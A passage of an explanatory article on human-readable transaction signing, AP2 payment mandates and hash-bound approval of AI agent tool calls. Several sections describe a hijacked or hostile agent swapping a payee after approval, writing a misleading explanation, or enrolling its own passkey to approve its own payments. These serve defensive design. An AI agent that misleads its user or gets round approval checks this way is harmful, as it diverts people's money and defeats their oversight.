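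A computer can easily compare all 40 digits of an address, and the better remedies rely on this. A wallet can hide suspected look-alike addresses from the transaction history, or warn the user when an address resembles one they have paid before but doesn't match it. Tsuchiya and colleagues also suggest using names in place of addresses, though they point out that criminals already register misspelled names to deceive users in the same way. A saved list of known payees probably protects an agent's user better than checking the ends of an address by eye, however carefully.

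### Checking a hash on a second machine

Some security specialists would object that an unreadable value is still useful to a person who has an independent copy to compare it with. The signer enters the intended transaction on a second computer, which calculates its hash, and refuses to sign if the hardware device shows a different one. A few wallets prompt users to make this check, and a proposal called ERC-8213 would standardise a fingerprint for it.

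Comparing the hash on the signing device with one calculated on a second computer would very likely have exposed the Bybit theft, if the signers' devices had displayed a hash. The two hashes would have differed, because the second computer would have hashed a transfer of 13,000 ether while the Ledger was about to sign a delegatecall to an unfamiliar contract. The signer would not have needed to know what a delegatecall was. The check would have worked even if the second computer had used the transaction details stored on Safe's server, because the attackers' script had restored the original details there.

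But the signer has to compare the whole string. Address poisoning works because people check only the first and last few characters, and the same habit would defeat this check. The first four and last four digits have 16<sup>8</sup> possible combinations, about 4.3 billion. If an attacker could vary some harmless part of the malicious transaction and test hashes as fast as Tsuchiya and colleagues' graphics card generated addresses, finding a match would take about eight seconds.

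The second machine also has to be independent of the first. It protects against a tampered website, malware on the signer's usual computer, and changes to the transaction on its way to the device, but not if both machines run the same compromised software or get their details from the same false source. It also can't detect a bad transaction that somebody entered correctly, because matching hashes show only that the two transactions are the same.

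An exchange that moves millions every two or three weeks can train a few people to check the data, keep a separate computer for it and give them ten minutes per transaction. Cyfrin goes further and wants executives who sign for large sums to be able to decode the raw data themselves. Very few private users will do either for a payment of 25 dollars.

A shopping agent's user often has no independent copy of the payment details to enter into a second machine. If that machine gets the details from the agent, the hashes will match even when the payment address belongs to a thief.

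## How is encoded data turned into readable values?

A person without a second copy of a payment can't check it by comparing hashes, so they need the data translated into readable values. Translating even a simple payment requires facts that the data do not contain. Other people have to supply those facts, any of which can be wrong.

### Decoding a payment of 25 dollars

Suppose the agent prepares the payment to Bean & Byte as an ordinary token transfer. A token such as USDC is a contract that records how much each address owns. The wallet therefore sends its instruction to the USDC contract, and the coffee shop's address appears only inside the instruction. Developers call such an instruction *calldata*. This one is 68 bytes long. With spaces added, and a sample address in place of the shop's, it reads:

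```
a9059cbb
00000000 00000000 00000000 5aaeb605 3f3e94c9 b9a09f33 669435e7 ef1beaed
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 017d7840
```

The wallet decodes it in four steps.

1. It identifies the function. The first four bytes, a9059cbb, are the *selector*, which is the start of the Keccak-256 hash of the text `transfer(address,uint256)`. Nobody can reverse the hash, so the wallet needs a list of function definitions to find one that produces this selector. The definition also says that an address and a whole number follow, each padded with zeros to 32 bytes.
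2. It reads the recipient's address from the last 40 digits of the second line. It then looks for a name for that address in the user's contacts or in a public directory such as the Ethereum Name Service (ENS).
3. It converts the amount from hexadecimal. 0x17D7840 is 1×16<sup>6</sup> + 7×16<sup>5</sup> + 13×16<sup>4</sup> + 7×16<sup>3</sup> + 8×16<sup>2</sup> + 4×16, or 25,000,000. This is plain arithmetic.
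4. It finds out which token the contract manages and how many decimal places that token has. USDC has six, so the wallet divides by 10<sup>6</sup> and shows 25 USDC.

| Outside knowledge | Correct display | Display if the knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Function definition | Send | "Allow to spend", if the wallet mistakes the call for `approve`, which takes the same two values |
| Token identity | 25 USDC | "25 USDC" for a worthless token with the same ticker |
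| Decimals | 25 USDC | "0.25 USDC", if the wallet assumes eight decimals |
| Name for the address | Bean & Byte | "Bean & Byte" for a thief's address |

Some mistakes would be easy to notice. If the wallet assumed 18 decimals, the screen would show 0.000000000025 USDC, and most people would stop. A wrong name or a counterfeit token is more dangerous, because the screen shows what the person expects.

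Even the examples in Ethereum's ERC-7730 specification, which exists to make amounts readable, contain a decimals error. They give the token DAI six decimals instead of 18, so a wallet that relied on them would display one DAI as a trillion DAI.

Even a correct function definition doesn't guarantee that the function does what its name suggests. Developers choose the names, so a contract can call its withdrawal function `deposit`, as Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin points out in *Blind Signing* (2026).

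### Labelled fields that remain hard to read

Wallets also sign messages, such as orders and permissions, that a contract will check later. Under EIP-712, an application sends the name and type of every field along with its value. The wallet can then show `value: 25000000` instead of a bare hash. What it signs is:

`digest = keccak256(0x1901 ‖ domain hash ‖ message hash)`

The symbol ‖ means joining data end to end. The domain usually identifies the application, the network and the contract that will check the signature, which stops anyone from reusing the signature with a different contract. The message hash covers the fields' names and types as well as their values, so a website can't relabel a field without changing the digest.

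The labels are therefore reliable, but they may not mean much to the user. Trail of Bits describes a currency swap where the wallet shows `amountOut: 800000000`, a list of two token addresses and `deadline: 1715157000`. To understand this, the user has to look up both tokens, apply the right decimals to each amount and convert the deadline to 8:30 am on 8 May 2024.

Long messages are harder to check. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal on the Ethereum Research forum, shows a hardware wallet displaying the 54th field of a message for its owner to check, with more fields still to come. In an example from the forum discussion *ERC-8213*, a user wants to approve a token and deposit it in one batch. The message fills three pages on a GridPlus device and eight on a Trezor, while a Ledger stops before showing all of it. Much of that length is encoded instructions for other contracts,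 which EIP-712 also left undecoded for Bybit's signers.

### What a descriptor file contains

ERC-7730, also called EIP-7730, puts the information a wallet needs to display a transaction readably in a separate file called a descriptor. The file has three main parts. The context lists the networks and contract addresses it applies to, the metadata gives facts such as the owner's name, and the display section specifies how to present each function. For a USDC transfer, the display section would label the function "Send", the number "Amount" and the address "To", and have the wallet format the number as a token amount.

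Under the specification, an application's developers are expected to write the descriptor because they know what its functions do. The earlier approach used a dedicated plugin for each brand of device. Trail of Bits counted fewer than 200 Ledger apps in June 2025, many of them simple wallets, and estimates that writing a descriptor takes a few hours.

Before using a descriptor, the wallet checks that the transaction's network and contract address match the descriptor's context, allowing for contracts whose fixed address forwards calls to replaceable code. It then takes each function definition in the descriptor, removes the parameter names, hashes the rest and looks for the selector a9059cbb. If it finds a match, it decodes the values and formats them according to the descriptor's instructions.

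Parts of the decoding can fail separately. If no function matches, the specification recommends showing "Unknown function" with the raw values. If the wallet can't identify the token, it should show the raw integer, unadjusted for decimals, with an "Unknown token" warning. If an address has no trusted name, the wallet shows the address itself. For an instruction nested inside another one, the wallet may show only a hash. If the contract has no descriptor, the user sees only what the wallet can decode by itself, or hexadecimal.

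Some ordinary payments are also hard to display accurately with a descriptor. A contributor to the forum discussion *EIP-7730* described a contract that makes several payments in order, some with the user's money and some with funds the contract already holds. Showing every payment overstates what the user will spend, but showing only the first could hide most of it. The contributor asked how a descriptor could show only the payments charged to the user.

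### The Clear Signing launch

Ledger proposed ERC-7730 in February 2024 and ran the first public registry of descriptors. On 12 May 2026, a working group of wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched ERC-7730 as a shared standard called Clear Signing, and the Foundation took over the registry (Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*). Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, explains that rival wallet makers had been reluctant to depend on a registry that a competitor controlled.

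Five days before the launch, Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 protocols, including Uniswap, Aave, Safe and Circle, the company behind USDC. That was a small fraction of the contracts in active use. The number has probably risen since May, but it is a poor measure of how often users see a descriptor. The share of transactions that wallets can describe would be a better measure, and it would be higher than the share of contracts because popular contracts handle more transactions.

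A descriptor also does nothing for a user whose wallet doesn't use it. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing overview*, a transaction that starts in another company's wallet appears in readable form on a Ledger device only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. Trezor had planned full support for the end of June 2026. The specification is still a draft, though version 2.1 of the file format is in use.

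Decoded output can be only partly readable, as Cyfrin's launch demonstration shows. Collins used its software to decode a deposit of one USDC into the lending service Aave, made through a Safe wallet with several signers. The output correctly identified both the Safe operation and the deposit inside it. But it didn't name the token, and it gave the amount as 1000000, which Collins uses elsewhere in the same post as an example of a value that isn't really readable.

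### Who vouches for the translation

A descriptor is its author's claim about what a contract does. If the author labels a transfer of ownership "Claim reward", a wallet that trusts the descriptor will display those words, even on an otherwise secure screen. The author can also mark fields as never to be shown, which can reduce clutter but can also hide a recipient.

A descriptor written in good faith can also mislead if an attacker controls one of its values. The specification gives the example template "Send {amount} to {recipient}" and a token whose name contains "to vitalik.eth". The wallet would display "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…", with the real recipient at the end, where a small screen might cut it off. The specification therefore recommends showing each value separately as well.

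Registry maintainers provide some protection by running automated checks and reviewing each submission. Ledger lists misleading labels among the common reasons for rejection. However, the developer guide *Implement ERC-7730* warns that the registry can contain malicious entries "by design" and leaves each wallet to select which entries to display.

ERC-8176 is meant to help wallets decide whether to trust a descriptor. An auditor compares the descriptor with its contract and signs a statement, called an attestation, about the descriptor's hash. Changing the descriptor changes the hash, so the attestation no longer applies. The first draft kept these signatures inside the descriptor file, but the launch version uses the Ethereum Attestation Service, a public record where auditors can also revoke their attestations. Wallets choose which auditors to trust and how many have to agree.

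An attestation can become outdated even if the descriptor file stays the same, because an upgrade may change what the contract does. In the forum discussion *ERC-8176*, one participant thought it unfair to make auditors monitor every contract they had reviewed, and proposed that descriptors specify where wallets should check for changes. Another participant asked what a wallet should do when developers vouch for their own descriptor and the contract has had no formal audit. One suggestion was to label it "published by the project" rather than "verified". Four Pillars adds that nobody pays auditors specifically to issue attestations, so reviews may not keep up with new descriptors.

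Revoking a bad descriptor may not protect anyone either. A contributor to *EIP-7730* pointed out that the wallet would then fall back to unreadable data, which many users will still be in the habit of approving for years to come. The contributor wanted wallets to warn users that the registry had removed the descriptor as malicious.

Critics have also objected to the registry for different reasons. One participant in that discussion called central registries "honeypots", because an attacker who compromised one could deceive users of many wallets at once. *ERC-8283* warns that if wallets start to block blind signing, a curated registry could determine which contracts people can use. It proposes a registry on the blockchain that anyone can write to, with attestations as the only source of trust. This removes the curator's control, but makes users depend even more on their wallet's choice of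 auditors.

An AI model could also explain the decoded data in everyday language. *ERC-8213* discusses this option for people who can't read technical fields, but mentions privacy concerns and the risk of model error. If the agent that prepared the payment also explains it, the user loses the independent check that the screen is supposed to provide.

### Decoding on the signing device

An accurate descriptor is little help if malware controls the screen. Four Pillars argues that in an attack like the one on Bybit, a compromised computer could show false values even when the descriptor is correct, so readable text in a software wallet isn't equivalent to readable text on a hardware wallet. To protect against this, the hardware wallet has to decode the data itself.

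Hardware wallets have little memory, and some never connect to a network. *Just-in-Time EVM Calldata Decoding*, by a hardware wallet developer, describes sending the decoding information with each transaction so that users don't have to load it beforehand. A device can check a function definition by hashing it and comparing the start of the hash with the transaction's selector. It can't check a name like "Bean & Byte" or a token's "six decimals" this way, because the selector covers neither, so it still needs an attestation or a trusted list for those. In May, the Clear Signing group was still working on a way to deliver descriptors to devices that stay offline.

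For contracts without a descriptor, the user can still fall back on the second-machine check, and ERC-8213 defines the fingerprint to compare:

`calldata digest = keccak256(length ‖ calldata)`

The coffee payment's length is 68. Collins reports that Keycard Shell was the first wallet to show this digest. The formula covers the recipient and the number 25,000,000, but not the network or the contract that receives the instruction. If malware redirected the same calldata to the contract for wrapped bitcoin, which has eight decimals, the payment would be a quarter of a bitcoin and the digest would still match. The user therefore also has to check the contract address.

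One critic in the discussion objected that no hash can give a person informed consent, because that requires a readable description. The proposer agreed that the fingerprint doesn't solve blind signing and said it was for technical users who want precision. The proposer also questioned how much readable text achieves. "Swap 5,000 USDC and send the tokens to you" doesn't establish whether the USDC is genuine or who "you" are. Replacing those words with addresses makes the sentence exact, but the user then has to compare addresses by eye and is again exposed to address poisoning.

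### Descriptions that the contract enforces

*Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, by the forum user GCdePaula, instead has the contract reject false descriptions. The contract's developers give it a function *f* that turns any instruction *m* into a sentence. The website fills in a description *d*, the wallet displays it, and the user signs *m* and *d* together. The website then submits only *m* and the signature. The contract computes *f*(*m*) and checks the signature against *m* and *f*(*m*). The check succeeds only if the user was shown the correct sentence. A hacked website could still show "Send 25 USDC to Bean & Byte" for a payment to a thief, but the contract would reject the payment.

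The extra computation may cost too much on Ethereum's main network, and the user may have to sign twice. In an older proposal, EIP-719, the contract approves a sentence template and the wallet fills it in. This is cheaper to run, but every wallet and contract would have to use the same template language.

In the debate that followed, one participant objected that a scammer could make a malicious contract more convincing by giving it a reassuring description. Defenders of the proposal replied that a contract can change only its own records, so the damage is limited to what the user entrusts to it. The proposal is meant for attacks like the one on Bybit, whose signers sent false instructions to the right contract. The reply is mostly right, but a malicious contract can also spend tokens that the user has already given it permission to spend. The objector still thought that an accurate-looking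 description would win unearned trust.

The same critic argued that a short sentence can't capture everything a complex program does, and that translations could introduce errors. The defenders answered that the sentence is only a summary and that auditors should check the code. They agreed that translation was a fair concern but didn't think it was a reason to reject the proposal, since developers could support several languages. The critic also thought Ledger's existing system was enough if each signer used a different brand of device and the devices stored descriptions of the most important contracts. MicahZoltu, who supported the proposal, replied that a device can't determine what a function means from the call alone. For example, it can't determine from `swap(x, y)` which token the user is selling. Stored descriptions solve that problem, but someone has to write and check them.

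*Onchain Clear Signing*, a 2026 proposal from Kampela, which makes offline signing devices, reduces the work for the contract. The contract stores a 32-byte hash of its display instructions, and the wallet sends the hash of the instructions it used with the call. If the two differ, the contract rejects the call. Kampela measured the extra cost at 3,764 to 3,979 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. But the contract's ordinary functions still work without this check, so a hacked website could request one of those instead, and the wallet would have to notice. Contracts that can't be upgraded can't add the check, so for them Kampela falls back on built-in descriptions and reviewed registries.

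Kampela also acknowledges that the hash can't show whether the developer described the contract truthfully. *ERC-8283* rejects the whole approach as "completely unsustainable in practice".

Wallets can avoid relying on a description by simulating the transaction and showing the predicted result. Four Pillars warns that an attacker can change the contract's state between the simulation and the signature, so that the screen shows a payment to the user but the transaction takes their money. In October 2026, the Ethereum Foundation said it was exploring "transaction assertions", which would enforce the outcome the user wanted. In one draft design, from Ethereum Improvement Proposals (2025), a contract inspects the transaction's changes to balances and records, and can undo them if they are not what the user approved.

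## How can the values shown be tied to what the agent then does?

A blockchain network carries out the instruction that a wallet signed, so an accurate translation of that instruction also accurately describes the payment. Most of an agent's actions have no such link between approval and execution. When a person approves a card payment or the deletion of a file, the button records only a "yes", and another program must then determine what was approved. If that program gets the details from the agent again, they may have changed since the person approved them.

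The usual remedy is to hash the details, make the person's approval cover that hash, and refuse any action whose details produce a different hash. Software compares the hashes, so the person never has to read them. AP2 does this for purchases, and Kodathala and colleagues describe a version for any tool call.

### The five roles in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and work on the standard now continues in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides a purchase among five roles, though one company may fill several.

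| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | finds the product, builds the order and carries documents between the others |
| Merchant | sets the price, signs the order and delivers the goods |
| Credential provider | holds the buyer's payment methods, as a digital wallet does |
| Merchant payment processor | charges the buyer |
| Trusted surface | shows the buyer the purchase and collects their approval |

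In AP2, a role is agentic if a language model handles any of its messages or processing. The shopping agent is normally agentic, and the merchant, credential provider and payment processor may be, but the trusted surface must not be. Even an agentic merchant must run its checks in deterministic code. AP2 has these rules because it assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and so treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the one that works for the buyer.

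The trusted surface could be a bank's app, a wallet, a browser, the phone's operating system, or an ordinary, non-AI part of the shopping agent's own app. In the last case, the company that provides the agent also holds the signing key, and must ensure that the agent can neither read the key nor use it without going through the screen. Merchants then have to decide which agent companies to trust, and they can't easily see how well a company has kept its agent and its key apart. Alternatively, an issuer such as the buyer's bank can provide a credential, and merchants that trust the issuer can accept mandates carried by many agents.

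### A coffee order with the buyer present

Suppose the agent has found coffee at Bean & Byte for 22 dollars, and the buyer, phone in hand, wants to pay by card. Under AP2 version 0.2, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent and Bean & Byte put together an order. Bean & Byte returns it as a checkout token, a JSON Web Token that lists the coffee and the total and carries the shop's signature.
2. The agent chooses one of the buyer's cards and assembles the contents of two mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the shop's token and a hash of it. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the card and the same hash.
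3. The trusted surface displays these contents and asks the buyer to confirm, for example with a fingerprint.
4. If the buyer agrees, the trusted surface signs both mandates and passes them back to the agent.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks the signature and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the payment token and the Checkout Mandate to Bean & Byte. The shop checks the signature, hashes its own latest checkout token and compares the result with the hash in the mandate.
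7. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate contains the same hash and charges the card. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates here are closed, because they cover one final purchase. (An open mandate sets limits for purchases the agent will make later.)

If the agent adds another bag of coffee after the buyer has approved, Bean & Byte has to issue a new checkout token, which has a different hash. The signed Checkout Mandate still contains the old hash, so the shop must refuse to complete the order. The agent also can't reuse the Payment Mandate for another order, because the payment processor would find the wrong hash in it.

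The agent also carries the checkout token from the shop to the screen, so it could alter the price on the way. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) handles the shopping that surrounds an AP2 payment, and its *AP2 Mandates Extension* addresses this risk by requiring the buyer's platform to verify the shop's signature before showing the checkout. The shop later confirms that the items and totals in the mandate match the current session. Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, neither may fall back to a checkout without them.

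Matching hashes show that two mandates refer to the same checkout, but the payee and amount can still differ, because the agent fills those in as separate fields in the Payment Mandate. The credential provider sees those fields without seeing the order, and AP2 requires the payment processor only to check that the payment is "appropriately scoped" to the checkout. The trusted surface receives both documents, so it can compare them. AP2 lists its duties as displaying the contents, obtaining consent and signing, but a careful implementation would also refuse to sign if the two totals differed.

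As with dynamic linking, a fraudulent shop that the agent chose would still pass every check.

AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace the signed documents when the buyer is present to approve the final order. If the trusted surface connects directly to a merchant's non-agentic system, the agent no longer carries the documents, and existing web security is enough. The signatures matter most when the documents have to pass through the agent.

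### Which fields a person can read

AP2's documentation includes a worked example in which somebody buys a pair of gold trainers for 199 dollars. Its closed mandates contain a mixture of readable values and opaque ones:

| Field | Value in the example | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| `payee` | Demo Merchant, with an identifier and web address | yes |
| `payment_amount` | 19900, USD | after conversion to 199 dollars |
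| `payment_instrument` | a card ending in 4242 | yes |
| `checkout_jwt` | the shop's signed token, a long encoded string | after decoding, which gives the item, size, price, delivery and returns policy |
| `checkout_hash` | NivWhuqfzcvZ… | no |
| `transaction_id` | NivWhuqfzcvZ… | no |

The last two values, `checkout_hash` in the Checkout Mandate and `transaction_id` in the Payment Mandate, are the same hash under different names. The shop and the payment processor use them to check that they are dealing with the same order. A good approval screen can leave both out.

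Splitting the purchase into two mandates also protects the buyer's privacy, because the card network receives only the hash of the order and can check the payment without learning what the buyer bought. But someone who knew the shop and the price could identify the order by hashing every likely one. AP2 therefore requires the shop to sign with a method that includes a random number, which changes the token and its hash. UCP points out that another passage in AP2 contradicts this by allowing any signing method as long as the token contains enough randomness. Each UCP checkout has a unique identifier, which may be enough.

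Older descriptions of AP2 use different names for the mandates. Version 0.1 of AP2 had a Cart Mandate, an Intent Mandate and a Payment Mandate, which correspond roughly to the current ones:

| Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Cart Mandate, approving a final order | closed Checkout Mandate |
| Intent Mandate, for a purchase in the buyer's absence | open Checkout Mandate, with an open Payment Mandate |
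| Payment Mandate, informing the card network and bank that an agent was involved | Payment Mandate, authorising the payment itself |

The Payment Mandate kept its name but now also contains the details of the payment, which were in the Cart Mandate in version 0.1.

### The same method for any tool call

AP2 covers purchases, but an agent also sends email, deletes files and runs commands. Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up, which applies the same idea to all of these actions. Its gateway, a program on a separate computer, receives the agent's tool calls and carries out the approved ones. The agent can send requests to the gateway but can't change its code or records.

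When the agent asks to pay Bean & Byte, the gateway first puts the call into a canonical form, meaning one fixed way of writing it. This is necessary because the same JSON data can be written in many ways. A program may put the payee before the amount or add a space after each colon without changing the meaning, but either difference would change the hash. The gateway uses a standard called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and prescribes one way of writing each number. In simplified form, the coffee payment becomes:

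`{"amount":2200,"currency":"USD","deadline":"2026-12-11","payee":"bean-and-byte","tool":"pay"}`

The full version also records the user, the session, the type of each value and the time at which the request expires.

Sorting the fields doesn't remove every difference, so the gateway also standardizes the values. It converts email addresses to lower case, expands file paths and, when it runs the action on its own computer, follows shortcuts to the files they point to. It rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list, and allows at most one amount and one currency per call.

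The remaining steps are:

1. The gateway computes *h* = SHA-256(canonical call) and stores the call.
2. It produces an approval card from the same canonical call and sends it to the user's phone, bypassing the agent.
3. The phone receives a challenge, which is the hash of a small record containing *h*, an identifier for this approval and a nonce. If the user approves, the phone signs the challenge with a passkey.
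4. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and carries out the stored call.

The agent sees only the approval's identifier and the result, so even a hijacked agent cannot edit the card or supply the arguments that finally run.

If the payee changes to acct-9021, the canonical call changes, so its digest becomes a different value, *h*′. What happens next depends on when the payee changed.

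| When the payee changes | Result |
|---|---|
| before the card appears | the card shows acct-9021, and the user can refuse |
| after approval, when the agent sends the call again | the gateway finds that *h*′ differs from *h*, returns an error and pays nobody |
| after approval, with the old signature attached to a new request | the signed challenge contains *h*, so the check fails |

The user has to notice only the change made before the card appears, because the other two fail automatically.

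The challenge is a record with named fields because joining the values end to end would be ambiguous. Approval 12 with nonce 345 and approval 123 with nonce 45 would both give 12345, so a signature for one could also be used for the other.

Two programs can still compute different digests for the same values if they write the data differently. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also ties approvals to a digest, but it writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would give a different digest in a checker written in another language. This mismatch would lead to a refused action rather than a wrong one. AP2 avoids the problem for payments by writing amounts as whole numbers of cents.

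Implementations can also either keep the original text or reconstruct it. AP2 recommends storing the exact encoded string so that anyone can hash it again during a dispute. UCP uses the canonical form because mandates may pass through several companies' systems, each of which might rewrite the JSON, and someone may need to verify them months later. With the canonical form, any of those companies can reproduce the signed text from the data alone.

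Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that none of the components is new. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a very similar construction for actions such as a wire transfer of 2.4 million dollars. It is an Internet-Draft, an unfinished proposal to the body that standardises internet protocols. In the draft, the approver's signature also covers the name of the service meant to accept the approval. The approval in its example expires after 15 minutes.

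The extra computation takes little time. On a laptop, Kodathala and colleagues measured about 3.5 milliseconds for the gateway to process a call that needs approval, and about the same to check the signature. Ensuring that the agent has no other way to pay is harder. If the agent also has the buyer's card number, it can bypass the gateway and type the number into a website. AP2 addresses this by having the credential provider release a payment token only after checking the Payment Mandate. Schrock considers the method strongest when the system that performs the action, such as the bank's payment system, verifies the approval itself, and weaker when software in between does the check.

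A digest also fixes only the text of a call, not what the text refers to. If the payment system changes the bank account behind "bean-and-byte" between approval and payment, *h* stays the same and the money goes to the new account. To prevent this, the gateway has to look up the account first and include the account number in the canonical call.

### Binding and rendering can fail separately

The construction combines binding, which ensures that the call that runs is the one the user's device signed, with rendering, which ensures that the card describes that call accurately. A system can have either without the other, though people often treat them as one feature.

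If the gateway lets the agent write the card, the user's approval can be bound to the call even though the card was not rendered from it. For example, the agent requests a payment to acct-9021 but writes "22 dollars to Bean & Byte" on the card. The phone signs the digest of the payment to acct-9021, and the gateway carries out that payment. Every cryptographic check succeeds, but the text the user approved has no connection to the call.

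Sample code can have a milder form of the same weakness. Kodathala and colleagues found that in AP2's reference implementation, the signed mandate contains the payee's identifier, but the sample approval card shows the name the merchant chose. Two merchants with the same name would look the same on the card. The fault is in the sample card, since the signed mandate still distinguishes them.

An example in AP2's documentation shows how a wallet could display values that differ from those the user authorizes. The agent requests approval to buy a rabbit for 150 dollars, and its request contains two separate objects. One holds the text for the confirmation screen, including "USD 150.00" and a table listing the rabbit. The other holds the mandates, where the amount is 15000 cents. The two match in the example, but the agent supplied both, so a wallet that displayed the text without comparing it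 with the mandates would be relying on the agent to describe the purchase accurately. Under AP2, the trusted surface should display the mandate contents, so it is safer for the wallet to generate the text itself from the mandates.

Protecting confidential data can also make a bound value unreadable. Schrock's draft allows sensitive details to appear in the action as hashes, and its example, a release of $2.4 million, hashes the beneficiary's account. The hash still commits the approver to one account, but the approver can't see who will receive the money unless the signing program has the real account number and checks it against the hash.

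A system can also render the values accurately without binding the user's approval to them. Suppose trusted software shows an accurate card for Bean & Byte, and the user reads every line and approves, but the system records only that the user said yes during this session. The agent then resumes with acct-9021 as the payee, and the payment goes through because the approval wasn't tied to the values the user checked. In an audit of ten agent frameworks, Kodathala and colleagues found that many still do not bind an approval to the exact arguments of a call.

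Binding has been called "the dependable half" and rendering "the fragile half", which seems right. Software can enforce a match between two digests every time, but an accurate card helps only a person who reads it. That is a reason to build binding first, although binding alone guarantees only that the system will carry out what the person approved, even if they were misled.

### What the formal proof assumes

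Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a protocol or finds a way to violate it. In their model, the agent is fully hostile. It chooses every call and all the explanatory text, sees each signature and can send any message to the gateway. The proof covers any number of sessions, but it depends on three assumptions about what the agent cannot control.

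One assumption is that the person decides from the trusted fields of the card, not from the agent's explanation. With this assumption removed, Tamarin found a case in which the explanation describes sending 5 to Alice while the call pays 500 to somebody else. The person believes the explanation and approves, and the signature is valid.

Another assumption is closed enrolment, meaning that only the person who holds the device can register the first passkey in their name. If the agent could register its own key for a user who had none, it could approve its own payments and every signature would verify. The gateway therefore accepts a first passkey only with a one-time code that reaches the user by another route. Schrock raises the same concern about companies, where an operator who manages the list of approvers can't forge a manager's signature but can add a new key under the manager's name.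 If an outside operator runs the list, the draft requires an administrator, or several existing approvers, to sign each new entry as well.

The last assumption is that the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge it gives to the phone. A passkey device doesn't display what it signs, so if the page showed the card for the coffee while giving the phone the challenge for a different pending payment, the phone would sign that challenge. The gateway would then carry out a payment the person had never seen.

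The agent can't cause this by itself, because the gateway serves the page and a passkey works only with the website that registered it. Someone would have to take over the gateway or its page, as the attackers who targeted Bybit did with Safe's website.

Some guarantees survive even when these assumptions fail:

| Guarantee | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The person approved the call that ran | all three assumptions |
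| The person's device signed the call that ran | closed enrolment |
| Each approval causes at most one execution | none of the three |

AP2 nevertheless says that once the signatures and hashes are verified, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw. This is true only if the trusted surface displayed the mandates accurately, which is the same assumption as relying on a page to show the true values.

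Schrock tries to narrow this gap with an optional hash. The signing program hashes the text it showed, and the approver's signature covers that hash too. An outsider who already trusts the signing program's key can later regenerate the text from the action and check that its hash matches. But a program that showed different text can still supply the hash of the correct text. Schrock accepts that a match doesn't prove that the text appeared on the physical screen or that the approver understood it.

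Also, the proof is about a model, not the running program. It assumes that two different calls never produce the same card. The researchers checked this in their code with automated tests, which can miss cases.

### What the card has to show

Producing the card from the canonical call prevents the agent from writing it, but the agent still chooses the values that go into the call. A careless layout can leave those values unclear or out of sight. Kodathala and colleagues therefore give rules for displaying them. For the coffee payment, a card that follows these rules would look roughly like this:

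```
PAY 2200 cents (USD) to "bean-and-byte"

Risk notes
  First payment to this payee

Arguments (the agent chose these names)
  arg.amount:   2200            [type: amount]
  arg.currency: "USD"           [type: currency]
  arg.deadline: "2026-12-11"    [type: date]
  arg.payee:    "bean-and-byte" [type: account]

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false)
  [tap to open]
```

The card gives the type of each value and puts text in quotation marks. Otherwise, the number 10 and the text "10" would look identical, although a program might treat them differently. This is meant to make any difference between two calls visible on their cards.

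The card's title lists every recipient. A payment may go to a single account, but an email can copy several people, and a file operation can affect more than one folder. The gateway treats each address, account, web link and file path as a recipient and checks whether the user has dealt with it before. A card that showed only the main recipient would be accurate but incomplete, and the user might not have approved the others.

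The card shows visible markers in place of characters that are invisible, look like blank space, or reverse the direction of the text around them. If a value contains a long run of blanks, the card shows how many there are so that they don't push the rest off the screen. It also shortens very long values, with a button to expand them and a warning that there is more to read. That warning is easy to ignore, so it is a weaker safeguard than Android Protected Confirmation's refusal to show a message that doesn't fit.

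Argument names appear in their own area because the agent may have chosen them. If an agent named an argument "Verified payee" and the card printed it in the same style as its own headings, the user might take it for a statement by the gateway. The "arg." prefix marks the name as part of the request. The agent may also claim that a user's message prompted the action, and the card labels that claim as unverified.

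These rules make the card exact but not pleasant to read. Most people would rather see "22 dollars to Bean & Byte by Friday" than "arg.amount: 2200". Trusted code can convert the amount and look up the shop's name. If the gateway adds a name from a registry, it should probably include both the name and the account in the canonical call before hashing the call. Otherwise the user's signature would cover the account but not the name they based their decision on.

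The agent's own explanation goes in a closed box at the bottom, labelled as untrusted. Kodathala and colleagues also leave it out of the canonical call, so the signature doesn't cover it. Schrock instead lets the agent add a reason of up to 280 characters to the data that the approver signs. The signature preserves a record of the reason, which an investigator would want if the agent had misled the approver, but it doesn't make the reason true. Both designs keep the agent's words from replacing the values taken from the action itself.

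## What should the agent itself say when it asks for approval?

Software can keep an agent's explanation off the approval card, but the agent has usually written to the user before the card appears. In products without a trusted card, the user has only the agent's message to rely on. AI developers have published rules on when an agent should stop and ask, but the rules are less specific about what the question should contain. Designers have to work most of that out from the principle that users should confirm readable values.

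### When the agent should ask

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked for extra care with actions that can be impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also imagined a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

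A new version of OpenAI's Model Spec followed on 29 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that when something is unclear or an action is costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This is a sensible trigger because a fraudster diverting a regular payment has to change the account, and the user has little reason to check a bill that the agent pays every month.

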